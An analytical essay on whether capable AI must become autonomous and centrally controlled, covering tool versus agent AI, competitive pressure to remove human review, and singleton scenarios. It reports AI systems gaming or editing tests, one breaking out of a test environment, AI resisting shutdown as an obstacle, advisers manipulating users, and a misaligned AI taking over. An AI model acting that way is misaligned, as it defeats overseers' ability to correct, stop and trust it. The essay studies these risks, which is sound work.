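# Whether advanced AI must be centralised and highly autonomous

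## What centralisation and autonomy mean, and how they differ from capability

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often predict that systems will become more capable, that they will act with less human approval as they do, and that one system, company or government will eventually control most of what AI does. A long record of progress supports the first prediction. The other two concern what AI is allowed to do on its own and who controls it, and people who agree about the first disagree sharply about them. Some think competition, or the nature of intelligence itself, makes both outcomes inevitable. Others think the outcomes depend on firms, laws and the distribution of resources, so capable AI could stay under close supervision or remain spread among many users.

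The dispute matters most for catastrophic risk. In the best-known scenario, a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of people, takes control of the world. To do this, it must be capable enough to overcome human opposition, act without anyone's approval, and command enough of the world's AI that no other system can stop it. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, addressed the last condition. He argued that the fear of all powerful AIs in effect merging into one agent assumes unified control over them, which does not follow from the fact that few companies build AI. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) covers the other two conditions. It plots capability against a cluster of agent-like traits, such as long-range planning and strategic awareness, and places the danger where both are high.

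If the three ingredients can vary separately, removing any one of them blocks this route to disaster but leaves others open, such as someone using an obedient system to do harm. If the three always occur together, capability is the only thing left to limit.

### Capability, autonomy and scope of action

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of what people permit it to do with the results. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out steps without human approval. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions and adjusts them in response to what happens, while a tool AI provides information or plans and leaves every action to people.

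*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability by imagining one agent, with the same model and tools, working on the same request with the user in five different roles. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT was released in 2022. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over at any time. A consultant comments while the agent plans and does the work. An approver steps in only before consequential actions, and an observer watches and can do little more than trigger an emergency stop. The agent's capability stays the same across the five roles, and only the division of decisions between user and agent changes.

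Scope of action is the range of things a system can and may affect, such as files, money, machines or other people. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for scope and autonomy. OpenAI's guide *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox determines which files Codex can modify and whether its commands can reach the network, while the approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask. Suppose a programmer copies a project into a test folder, lets Codex write only there, and turns off approval requests. Codex can then edit and run code for hours with nobody watching, without changing anything outside that folder and the computer's temporary directories.

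The combinations listed in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* include a stricter one, in which Codex reads files, never asks for anything and can alter nothing at all. Under another, Codex may edit files but has to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, which gives it a wider scope and less autonomy. The same model can run under each of them. Feng and colleagues make the point with a humbler case: an agent that can use only a calculator, but runs all day in the background with no one checking it, has high autonomy and very little reach. (They call the reach "agency", a word that other writers use for the whole bundle.)

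One Codex setting also shows how definitions of autonomy differ. It sends approval requests to a second AI, a reviewer agent, instead of to a person. Waiting for that reviewer makes an agent less autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition, which allows an agent's "user" to be another AI, but not if autonomy means acting without a human's approval. The reviewer may still prevent accidents, but anyone who counts approvals as evidence of human control needs to know whether a person gave them.

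In ordinary use too, AI agents take some actions with high autonomy and low stakes, and others with less autonomy and higher stakes. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from 1 to 10 for autonomy and again for risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are Claude's estimates, and risk here means the harm an error could do, so it is only a rough stand-in for scope. Both groups also come from the extremes of the distribution, so they show that such combinations occur but give little evidence of how common they are.

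*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that employers have long required a manager's approval even for some jobs that an employee could do alone. The team, from the oil company ExxonMobil, rates each AI agent separately for what it can do and what the company allows it to do. The capability rating sets the maximum autonomy. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions and who would be responsible for a failure, and they lower the permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. For example, people can undo a coding agent's changes if it saves them in a version history, but they can't undo the control commands an agent sends to a chemical process. The company has applied the scheme to a working data engineering agent, which it rated as highly capable but limited to a lower level of autonomy.

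The idea of a ceiling needs some care, because Zheng and colleagues describe their top capability level as "able to run entire operations independently". This rating already includes independence, so some of the link between capability and autonomy comes from the wording. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, observes that most evaluations of autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks. Measuring autonomy with a capability test will make the two rise together.

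### Four properties of an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a finer breakdown, grading AI agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect an environment, and it depends on how much the system can change and how consequential the environment is. A limited impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must carry out the system's suggestions, and 3 in the physical world. Goal complexity rises from a single aim that the system pursues directly, to goals it must break into competing subgoals, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks the system can handle, from one game to the full range of human cognitive work.

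| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated leading human professionals, chooses its moves without help, but it acts only on a simulated board and its only goal is to win. A Waymo car drives itself through real traffic, where mistakes can be irreversible, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5, a chat model from 2022, handles far more kinds of task than either, but it scores lowest for autonomy because a person has to start each task and check the answer, and it affects the world only through what people do with its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a browser and other software, scores the same for generality and one point higher on everything else.

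The most autonomous system in the table is therefore a narrow one, and the two most general are less autonomous than a self-driving car. Four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose and graded by judgement cannot show a trend, and all four are old by the standards of 2026, but they are evidence that autonomy and generality are different properties. The table does not score skill separately. AlphaGo was better at its task than any of the others were at theirs, yet it scores lowest on generality and goal complexity, the two properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie most closely to capability. "More capable" can mean better at one task, able to do more kinds of task, or able to manage longer and more complicated projects. An argument that one of these leads to autonomy may not hold for the others.

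Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a profile describes a system in its setting, so the same underlying model changes profile when someone connects it to new tools or gives it memory. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, values the profiles because they break agency into parts, whereas much earlier work classified systems only as agents or non-agents.

Ratings of self-driving cars depend heavily on which property the rater measures. Matteucci and colleagues rated Tesla's driving software "none/low" on their scale of agent-like traits, since it plans only a short way ahead within a narrow domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's car a 4 for autonomy and a 4 for goal complexity. The products differ, but most of the gap arises because the two sets of ratings measure different properties. A car can act without approval and have no long-term plans,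 whereas the takeover scenario requires a system that acts without approval and also has long-term plans.

### Three kinds of centralisation

Barnett wrote his post in reply to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had proposed describing the rise of AI by how "concentrated" it is, from one organisation in one country to many organisations in many countries. Barnett objected that the word covers three different things. Development is concentrated when a handful of actors produce most of the leading models, which one can measure by their share of revenue, research breakthroughs or compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems). The provision of AI services is concentrated when few companies host the models and sell access to them. If a single developer licensed its model to hundreds of hosts, development would be concentrated but provision would not.

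The third kind of centralisation, control, concerns who decides what AI systems do. It ranges from a single president controlling every major system to billions of users each setting their own tasks. Barnett's decentralised extreme also includes billions of AI agents pursuing their own separate goals, so decentralised control is not necessarily human control. In October 2024, he judged that development was becoming concentrated, that there was moderately strong evidence that provision was too, and that control was still diffuse.

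A commenter on the post replied that these are linked, because control depends on who holds the models and the hardware. Whoever holds either can cut everyone else off, and the commenter expected them to do so during a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI progress. The commenter also argued that if models and hosting are both widely spread, control must be too.

Barnett answered that people can rent control. Amazon owns the servers in its cloud business and would prevail in a conflict over any of them, but customers decide what software runs there, because Amazon depends on their payments and could not feasibly use every machine itself. Contracts and law can bind a host more tightly. For example, hosting an account does not give a bank the right to spend the money in it. In the terms of organisational economics, the host owns the asset and its customers hold many of the decision rights, meaning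 the authority over how the asset is used. Barnett conceded that observers might wrongly believe control was dispersed, and that a government able to nationalise AI companies at will may have been in control all along. He regarded such cases as mistakes about the facts that do not undermine the three concepts.

The reply works as a defence of the concepts but is weaker as a forecast, because a host depends on its customers only while renting out its machines is worth more than using them. Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could make using them worth more. A company that gained far more from an hour of computing in its own laboratory than from selling that hour might cut its customers off and pay the damages. The commenter's second claim is also flawed, because having thousands of independent owners does not guarantee dispersed control. A state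 might be able to command them all, or the copies of one model on their machines might share a goal and act on it together, forming the merged agent of the takeover scenario.

The table below crosses autonomy with centralisation of control, the kind of centralisation that the scenario requires. All four systems are real.

| | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | ExxonMobil's data engineering agent: one company sets its work and keeps its autonomy below what it could handle | Waymo's driverless cars: one company runs the fleet, and nobody approves each manoeuvre |
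| Decentralised control | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on default settings: each user chooses the task and approves each action | OpenClaw: a free personal agent that anyone can run and connect to their own email, calendar and messages |

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the company's fleet at 4,000 cars in October 2026 and its target at 20,000 by the end of 2027. Claude Code moves one column to the right when a user turns on automatic approval, even though the model is unchanged. Its row is less certain, because Anthropic builds the model, hosts it and could withdraw it, so the commenter's chain applies in full. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025, runs on the user's own machine but relies on a separate language model. Users who connect it to a commercial model depend on that provider, but those with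 enough hardware can avoid this by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public.

These examples are small compared with the case that worries people: Waymo controls its own cars and no one else's AI. The extreme of the top row is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. The best-known alternative is Eric Drexler's model of general AI as many task-focused services. Present examples can only partly show whether the other cells would stay occupied as AI approached the power of a singleton.

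### Four senses of "must"

When someone asserts that capable AI must become autonomous, or must end up under one centre of control, the word can carry four meanings.

Taken logically, the claim means that a highly capable system that waits for approval is a contradiction in terms. One clear counterexample refutes it. The Codex settings are a counterexample for autonomy, and a single powerful model that many firms host and many users direct would be one for centralisation.

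A technical "must" is harder to refute. It means that nobody can build or run a sufficiently capable system any other way. Autonomy might be necessary in this sense if the training that produces great ability also produces a system that pursues goals on its own, or if human approval becomes so slow and uninformed that a supervised system loses most of its usefulness. Centralisation might be necessary if only one or two projects could ever assemble the compute. Today's supervised agents are evidence against these claims at today's level of capability, but a defender can reply that the necessity begins at higher levels.

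Competition can force developers to build less restrained AI even when engineering does not require it. They may know how to build a restrained system but lose customers, investors or wars to rivals who did not restrain theirs. Matteucci and colleagues describe how planning and strategic awareness let a system work with more autonomy and greater effect, which brings economic and military advantages, especially against other AI systems. Whether competition makes such systems necessary depends on how large the advantage is, how many rivals there are, and whether an agreement or regulator can bind all of them.

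The political sense concerns what decision-makers will permit or impose. A government might nationalise the leading laboratories because no state would leave such power in private hands. Politics can also work against centralisation and autonomy. The European Union's AI Act already limits autonomy by requiring human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk.

Writers on this question often prove a claim in one sense of "must" and then draw a conclusion that relies on another. Feng and colleagues reject the idea that growing capability inevitably brings autonomy, because developers can choose how autonomous any given agent is. That answers the logical claim, and the technical claim for agents like the ones they describe, but it does not establish that developers who choose less autonomy will stay in business. Conversely, evidence that companies are handing more decisions to AI under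 commercial pressure is not evidence that a supervised system would be impossible to build, or that a law could not keep it supervised.

Two things can be logically independent and still occur together almost everywhere. Matteucci and colleagues compare capability to electricity generating capacity, and the dangerous traits to carbon emissions. The idea of electric power doesn't involve carbon, but countries that generated a lot of power tended to emit a lot of carbon because burning fuel was cheap and the equipment was already there. The connection was strong, but people could change its causes through new technology or different prices.

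Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, find a coupling of this sort between autonomy and scope. They draw the two as perpendicular axes, so any combination is conceivable, but argue that designers in regulated settings have to pair high autonomy with narrow scope, and wide scope with close supervision. When a system acts without checks, nobody is there to catch its errors, so it works reliably only if its scope is narrow. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal page can run unattended because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that can update those records or send formal notices needs an official to trigger each step. The curves they draw for this relationship are a sketch based on reasoning, not measurements. They describe the remaining combination, in which a system takes consequential actions on its own, as a "theoretical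 high-value target". Waymo's cars already combine high autonomy with effects that nobody can undo, and they manage it by keeping to a single kind of task.

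## The case that capable AI will become autonomous

Much of the case that capable AI will become autonomous grew out of replies to a proposal for keeping it supervised. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell considered recommending the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, advised against it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He complained that the institute assumed any advanced AI would be an agent and had overlooked a safer design he called "tool AI".

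Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He generalised this into two short programs that begin with the same step: calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given the existing data, D. An agent then executes A, while a tool explains A to the user, along with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the execution with a display. For example, IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its best answers with a score for each.

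Karnofsky thought such a system could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent of the same ability. He distinguished it from an oracle, which the institute described as an agent with its own goals, confined and allowed only to answer questions. A tool has no goals, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, was less sure that this was a new category. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he called the proposal a planning oracle that does not modify itself.

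Even Google Maps may be a poor example of a tool. The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the app earns money from use, that Google doubtless experiments on its users to increase that use, and that the app's suggestions change the traffic it predicts, because so many drivers follow them. Drivers approve only their own routes, so nobody approves the combined effect on a city's streets.

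### People as the slowest step

Branwen makes two arguments against relying on tool AI, one about economics and one about learning. The economic argument is that a person who has to approve every action eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including two that a person spends reviewing the results. AI can speed up the other eight hours, so p is 0.8. If AI does that part ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster, and at a hundred times faster, the whole job still goes only 4.8 times faster. The review takes two hours however good the AI becomes, so the whole job can never go more than five times faster.

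| Speed of the AI's part | Job with review | Job without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 3.5 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 2 hours 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 2 hours | 29 seconds | 251 times faster |

The last column shows why we should expect the pressure to grow. Removing the reviewer makes little difference while the AI is slow but a very large one once the AI is fast, even though the reviewer is no worse at the job than before.

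Branwen's clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If a person accounted for half the delay in each decision, faster computers could at most double the firm's speed, and it would lose to firms with no such person. Trading this fast is also risky. In 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned, and the firm lost heavily before its staff could work out what was wrong. Branwen finds this unsurprising, since no profitable firm in that business could have many people involved in its trading decisions.

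A human reviewer can become a burden by making mistakes as well as by being slow. In advanced chess, people and computers play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the computer did most of the playing, and its human partners, often not grandmasters, added a good deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. Because computers had improved and people had not, having a person approve each move went from useful to harmful, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

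Staff shortages can have the same effect. Branwen describes a US Air Force that could not hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, so operational pressure was pushing those who remained to approve the drones' actions without real scrutiny.

The weak point of Amdahl's law as a forecast is that it treats the two hours of review as fixed. A company can check a sample of jobs, approve a plan once instead of every step, or use another AI to pick out the doubtful cases. If the reviewer in the example checked one job in ten, review would average twelve minutes a job and the ceiling would rise from five to fifty. But nobody would approve the other nine jobs, so the company would have escaped the limit by making most of the work autonomous. Hiring more reviewers would let it get through more jobs while a person still checked each one, but any single job would take as long as before. That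 is acceptable for processing insurance claims but not for trading shares, where each decision has to be fast.

### Fast decisions and slow ones

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts the economic argument for tactical decisions but rejects it for strategic ones. Tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, reward speed so heavily that people who insist on making them themselves will lose. Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and people may disagree about what would count as a good result. An AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from, which takes a little longer and sacrifices very little quality.

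Drexler uses American nuclear strategy to show how slow decisions can be combined with fast responses. Officials have planned and revised the strategy over decades, yet it provides for immediate retaliation. Leaders with superhuman advisers could likewise approve a strategy and leave its details to machines. In an emergency, they could scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because handing over each higher level of decision would bring more risk and less benefit.

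Drexler makes a similar distinction for AI research, where the pressure for speed might be greatest. Having a person take part in each experiment slows the research down, but a person can set its objectives, or watch what it produces and intervene when something looks dangerous, without necessarily delaying it.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition will remove people from every decision, but it concedes a lot, since most of what companies and armies do is tactical. The boundary between strategic and tactical decisions can also move. A shop that reviews its prices every quarter is making a strategic decision, but if its rivals' AI systems start changing prices every minute, the shop has to respond in minutes too. Drexler thinks that surprises requiring a superhumanly fast change of strategy will be rare, which is plausible while most of the world moves at a human pace, but less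 so if AI speeds everything up.

Advanced chess raises another difficulty, because people used to choose well among the computer's suggestions and later chose badly. But chess players agree on what it means to win. When a government chooses between a cheaper energy supply and a cleaner one, part of the question is what its citizens want, and better calculation doesn't settle that. Drexler's distinction therefore protects human choice best where the options serve different goals, and gives little protection where everyone shares a goal and the machine is better at reaching it.

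### Acting as a way of learning

On the economic argument alone, a tool could be as clever as an agent, only slower to use. Branwen also argues that the tool would be less clever, because choosing actions is part of how a system learns and thinks.

An earlier version of this point, by Yudkowsky, appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He wrote that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan what knowledge to acquire and find the right answer among countless possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that ordinary software also searches for the best answer among many, yet works well as a tool.

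Branwen makes the argument in more detail. Neural networks that can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, an ability called attention, translate text and recognise images better than those that cannot. A network can also decide how long to compute, taking longer on harder problems. It can choose its next training examples, which helps because a network trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog. Learning algorithms can choose the settings and even the design of other networks, and a trained system can decide when to consult a database or run other software.

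A toy problem shows how large the gain from choosing data can be. Suppose every number from 0 to 1 is either "low" or "high", and a system has to find the dividing line to within a thousandth. If it learns from numbers picked at random, it needs about a thousand labelled examples. If it can choose the numbers, it needs only about ten, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining range and halve that range with every answer. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples needed falls from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

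For some skills, a fixed set of data may contain almost nothing to learn from. For example, a robot arm moving at random will hardly ever pick up an object, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes. A system can learn to pick up objects by trying a movement, keeping what worked and trying again. Similarly, AlphaGo's designers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

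Branwen concedes that systems like these are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but he expects them to win as hardware improves and tasks become harder. That forecast has held up well. But few of the examples involve autonomy. A network that ignores the background of a photograph is under no less human supervision as a result. AlphaGo acted millions of times in training, but only on simulated boards, and a player could use the finished program as Karnofsky suggested, by asking it for good moves and then deciding which to play. Karnofsky's definition of a tool covers what a system does with its answer, not how it learned to produce it. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that very capable systems will have learned by acting, though they may have done so only in a simulation or a sandbox.

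The argument has more force when a system needs to act while it works. An AI research assistant that can run searches, test code and follow up on surprises will give better answers than one that cannot. Karnofsky anticipated this, and would treat the tool's data as fixed, allow it a few safe ways to collect more, and have it propose anything further for people to approve. Once a kind of request proved reliable, people could stop reviewing it. This is a sensible way to run such a system, but each step makes the tool a little more of an agent.

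### The short proof and what it leaves out

Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can always decide to do nothing except communicate. Where acting is no help, it can behave as a tool and do equally well. Where acting helps, it can do better. In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, let A be the larger set open to an agent, and let V(x) be how well a strategy x performs. Since A contains everything in T,

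max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best strategies in the two sets, and training may not find either. A larger set takes longer to search. Branwen explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

The comparison also leaves out the tool's user, who can carry out its advice. Together, the tool and its user can do nearly everything the agent can, with a delay. The size of the agent's advantage then depends on how much the delay matters, which is again a question of Amdahl's law.

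V may also leave out some costs. An agent with access to a company's bank account needs security controls, insurance and monitoring even on days when it does nothing. Its errors also take effect before anyone sees them. Suppose dropping review saves £10 a job, and review used to catch one serious error in every thousand jobs. Dropping it then saves money only if such an error costs less than £10,000. A company might drop review even if errors cost more than that, when other people bear the cost.

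The most important assumption is that the agent chooses by V, the measure its owners care about. If it pursues something slightly different, the extra options can make matters worse, because it will use them whenever they serve its own measure. It can still restrict itself to giving advice, but its owners can't rely on it to do so when they would want it to. In one of Branwen's own examples, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". That is an improvement by YouTube's measure, but viewers may not have wanted to be led there.

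### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool could lead people to create an agent just by doing its job. Suppose its users ask for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is clever and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The cleverer the AI, the better this plan becomes. People may not recognise it as a proposal to build an agent, because it could be a complicated scheme that creates one as a side effect, or an arrangement that gets people into the habit of consulting the tool often and always following its advice.

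A commenter replied that people can ask for a limited result and then tell the system to stop. On this view, an AI asked to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent devoted to paperclips, because that agent would not stop at a million. The response was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not restrict what is in the plan.

Drexler has a better reply, at least to the fear that a tool would manipulate its users into accepting such a plan. If developers train an adviser to produce results, its score is the probability that the client accepts its plan multiplied by the plan's value if accepted, so it can raise its score by being persuasive or by hiding the drawbacks. If they score it only on how valuable the plan would be once accepted, being persuasive doesn't raise its score. Drexler admits that the market may reward the persuasive adviser anyway, just as it rewards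 news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

An honest adviser might still recommend building an agent, because that might be the best plan. But its users can refuse, or rule out such plans from the start, just as they would set a budget. Armstrong's argument shows that the option will be available and will look attractive. Whether people take it depends on the same gains and risks as before, and on whether they can recognise it inside a plan too complicated for them to follow.

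### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), claims that succeeding at long tasks is more or less the same thing as having something like wants. In a long project, such as building a new kind of factory, unforeseen problems keep arising. To finish, a system must keep noticing them, finding ways round them and returning to its target. Soares calls this wanting in a behaviourist sense, which describes what the system does and implies nothing about what it feels. A chess program "wants" checkmate in this sense, because it keeps working towards it however its opponent plays.

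He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want food, warmth and admiration, and they invented birth control. Training might likewise give an AI a mixture of goals that only overlapped with the intended one. If the AI were very good at removing obstacles, it would treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

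*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives early examples. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, or by changing the tests. Nobody had asked for this, and the developers did not want it. The examples support both of Soares's claims to some extent, because the models got round obstacles and their aims were not quite what their users meant. They are weaker evidence about autonomy, because a model can cheat on a test and still wait for permission before running each command, which gives somebody a chance to notice.

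Soares calls his first claim almost tautological, and it is hard to deny if wanting just means reaching a target in spite of obstacles. But the claim only describes behaviour within a task. A system might pursue a project stubbornly for a week and still stop as soon as its manager tells it to, because stopping on request was part of the task. Soares needs his second claim to show that a persistent system would also resist being stopped. That claim is about training going wrong, so it depends on how well developers can control what their systems learn.

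Drexler objects that a long project need not be one long task for one system. He discusses an example from an earlier paper by Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many different jobs, from modelling cells to judging grant proposals, and that different systems could do them. The law already requires human oversight of several of these jobs, including clinical trials. In engineering, similarly, one component can discuss what the client wants, another can turn this into a specification, and others can generate and test designs.

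Dividing a project into small jobs limits what each component can do on its own, but a person or an AI still has to coordinate the work when a trial fails and the budget runs out in the same month. If people do this, they keep control of the direction, and the project moves no faster than they can rethink it. If an AI does it, that AI has the persistence that Soares describes, even if every component under it has a limited job.

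### Competition as selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes the combined pressures as a process of evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits spread more than others. Companies build many different systems, copy the designs that do well and abandon the rest.

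Hendrycks imagines how a company might lose control of its AI without ever deciding to give it up. At first people check the AI's work carefully, but after months without a correction they stop, to save time. After an AI has spent a year writing successful advertisements from detailed instructions, the company asks it only for a new campaign based on what worked before. An AI with a vague goal needs more freedom in how to pursue it, so the company gives it a bank account, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do the same lose out to those that do. His later lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), list what drives this process: the advantages of autonomy, the cost and unreliability of people, open-ended goals, and systems that adapt and improve themselves.

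The early steps are Karnofsky's procedure for giving a tool more freedom, in which people stop reviewing whatever has proved reliable. Karnofsky describes this as careful engineering and Hendrycks as the loss of control, and both could be right. A year without errors is good evidence of how reliably a tool does that year's tasks, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a vaguer task with access to a bank account.

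Hendrycks goes further and predicts that the AI systems that spread most will be selfish. He argues that an agent told never to break the law will tend to lose to one told not to get caught, because it has fewer options. He uses "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it even to AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist objects that Hendrycks offers only verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. Without a formal model, it is hard to say how strong the competition would have to be to produce this result, or how large a penalty for breaking the law would reverse it.

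In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks bases his argument on the wrong kind of evolution. Natural selection in the wild is blind, and it usually produces selfish animals. Dog breeders, by contrast, chose which dogs would reproduce, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people wanted them to be. AI systems are like dogs in this respect as long as people decide which ones to copy and sell. Fierce commercial competition does not change this if customers and regulators reward safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become much safer, although some of its early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

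Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it far less well. They also concede to Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision, selection would favor the selfish ones and the danger would be grave.

Their objection is convincing about selfishness but much less so about autonomy, because a breeder can want an animal that works without supervision. A good sheepdog, for example, is obedient and needs few commands. Customers choosing between AI systems may similarly prefer one that is safe, does what they meant and rarely asks them anything. Selection by people could therefore produce systems that are both well behaved and highly autonomous. Aviation is consistent with this, since it became safer while autopilots took over more of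 the flying, though pilots stayed on board.

### What the case predicts

If people become the slowest step, human approvals should disappear first where speed decides who wins and where mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo. More should disappear as AI gets faster and makes fewer errors, and companies that keep them should lose business to rivals that don't. In one field after another, people working with AI should at first do better than the AI alone, then no better, then worse, as happened in advanced chess.

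If Branwen is right about learning, the best systems will be those that learned by acting, even when their only job is to give advice. If Soares is right, systems that can do longer tasks will also be more persistent, and will more often try to get round obstacles such as a missing permission. Hendrycks's account implies that companies will give their systems vaguer goals and more resources, and will rarely reverse either change.

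Drexler would expect AI systems to take over fast tactical decisions while people kept choosing strategies, even after the machines' strategic advice had become better than any person's. If boards and governments routinely let AI systems choose their strategies, and did better for it, that would count against his view. The views of Branwen and Hendrycks would be less plausible if the most successful companies still had people approving every consequential step years after their systems could manage without that approval.

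Early attempts to settle the matter were premature. Karnofsky once guessed that the difference between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unworried about the institute's scenarios, but he dropped this guess after getting to know the field better (*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, 2016). In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, one contributor, writing before coding agents became common, judged both sides fairly wrong because AI had become much more general than supporters of tool AI expected but was still "extremely non-agentic". Products such as Codex and Claude Code have since made the second half of that judgement out of date, and they confirm that companies will build agents and customers will buy them. But both products still let users require approval for actions, and it remains open whether users will keep that setting on.

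## The case that one project or system will dominate

Even if every AI system acted without human approval, the world might still contain thousands of them, with different owners and none able to overpower the rest. The best-known argument that one would dominate is Nick Bostrom's, developed most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). It has three steps: AI that improves AI turns a small lead into a large one, the large lead gives its holder the power to dominate everyone else, and the holder uses that power to become the world's highest authority.

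### From a lead to a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world with a single highest authority, which can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a machine that nobody could overpower would qualify. People could also form a singleton without a government if they all came to hold the same values, or all enforced the same moral code against anyone who broke it.

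A singleton does not have to run everything. Bostrom allows for a machine that enforces a few background rules, hardly noticed by people, while independent agents pursue their own goals. Of Barnett's three kinds of centralisation, a singleton requires only centralised control at the highest level, so many companies could still develop AI and sell AI services.

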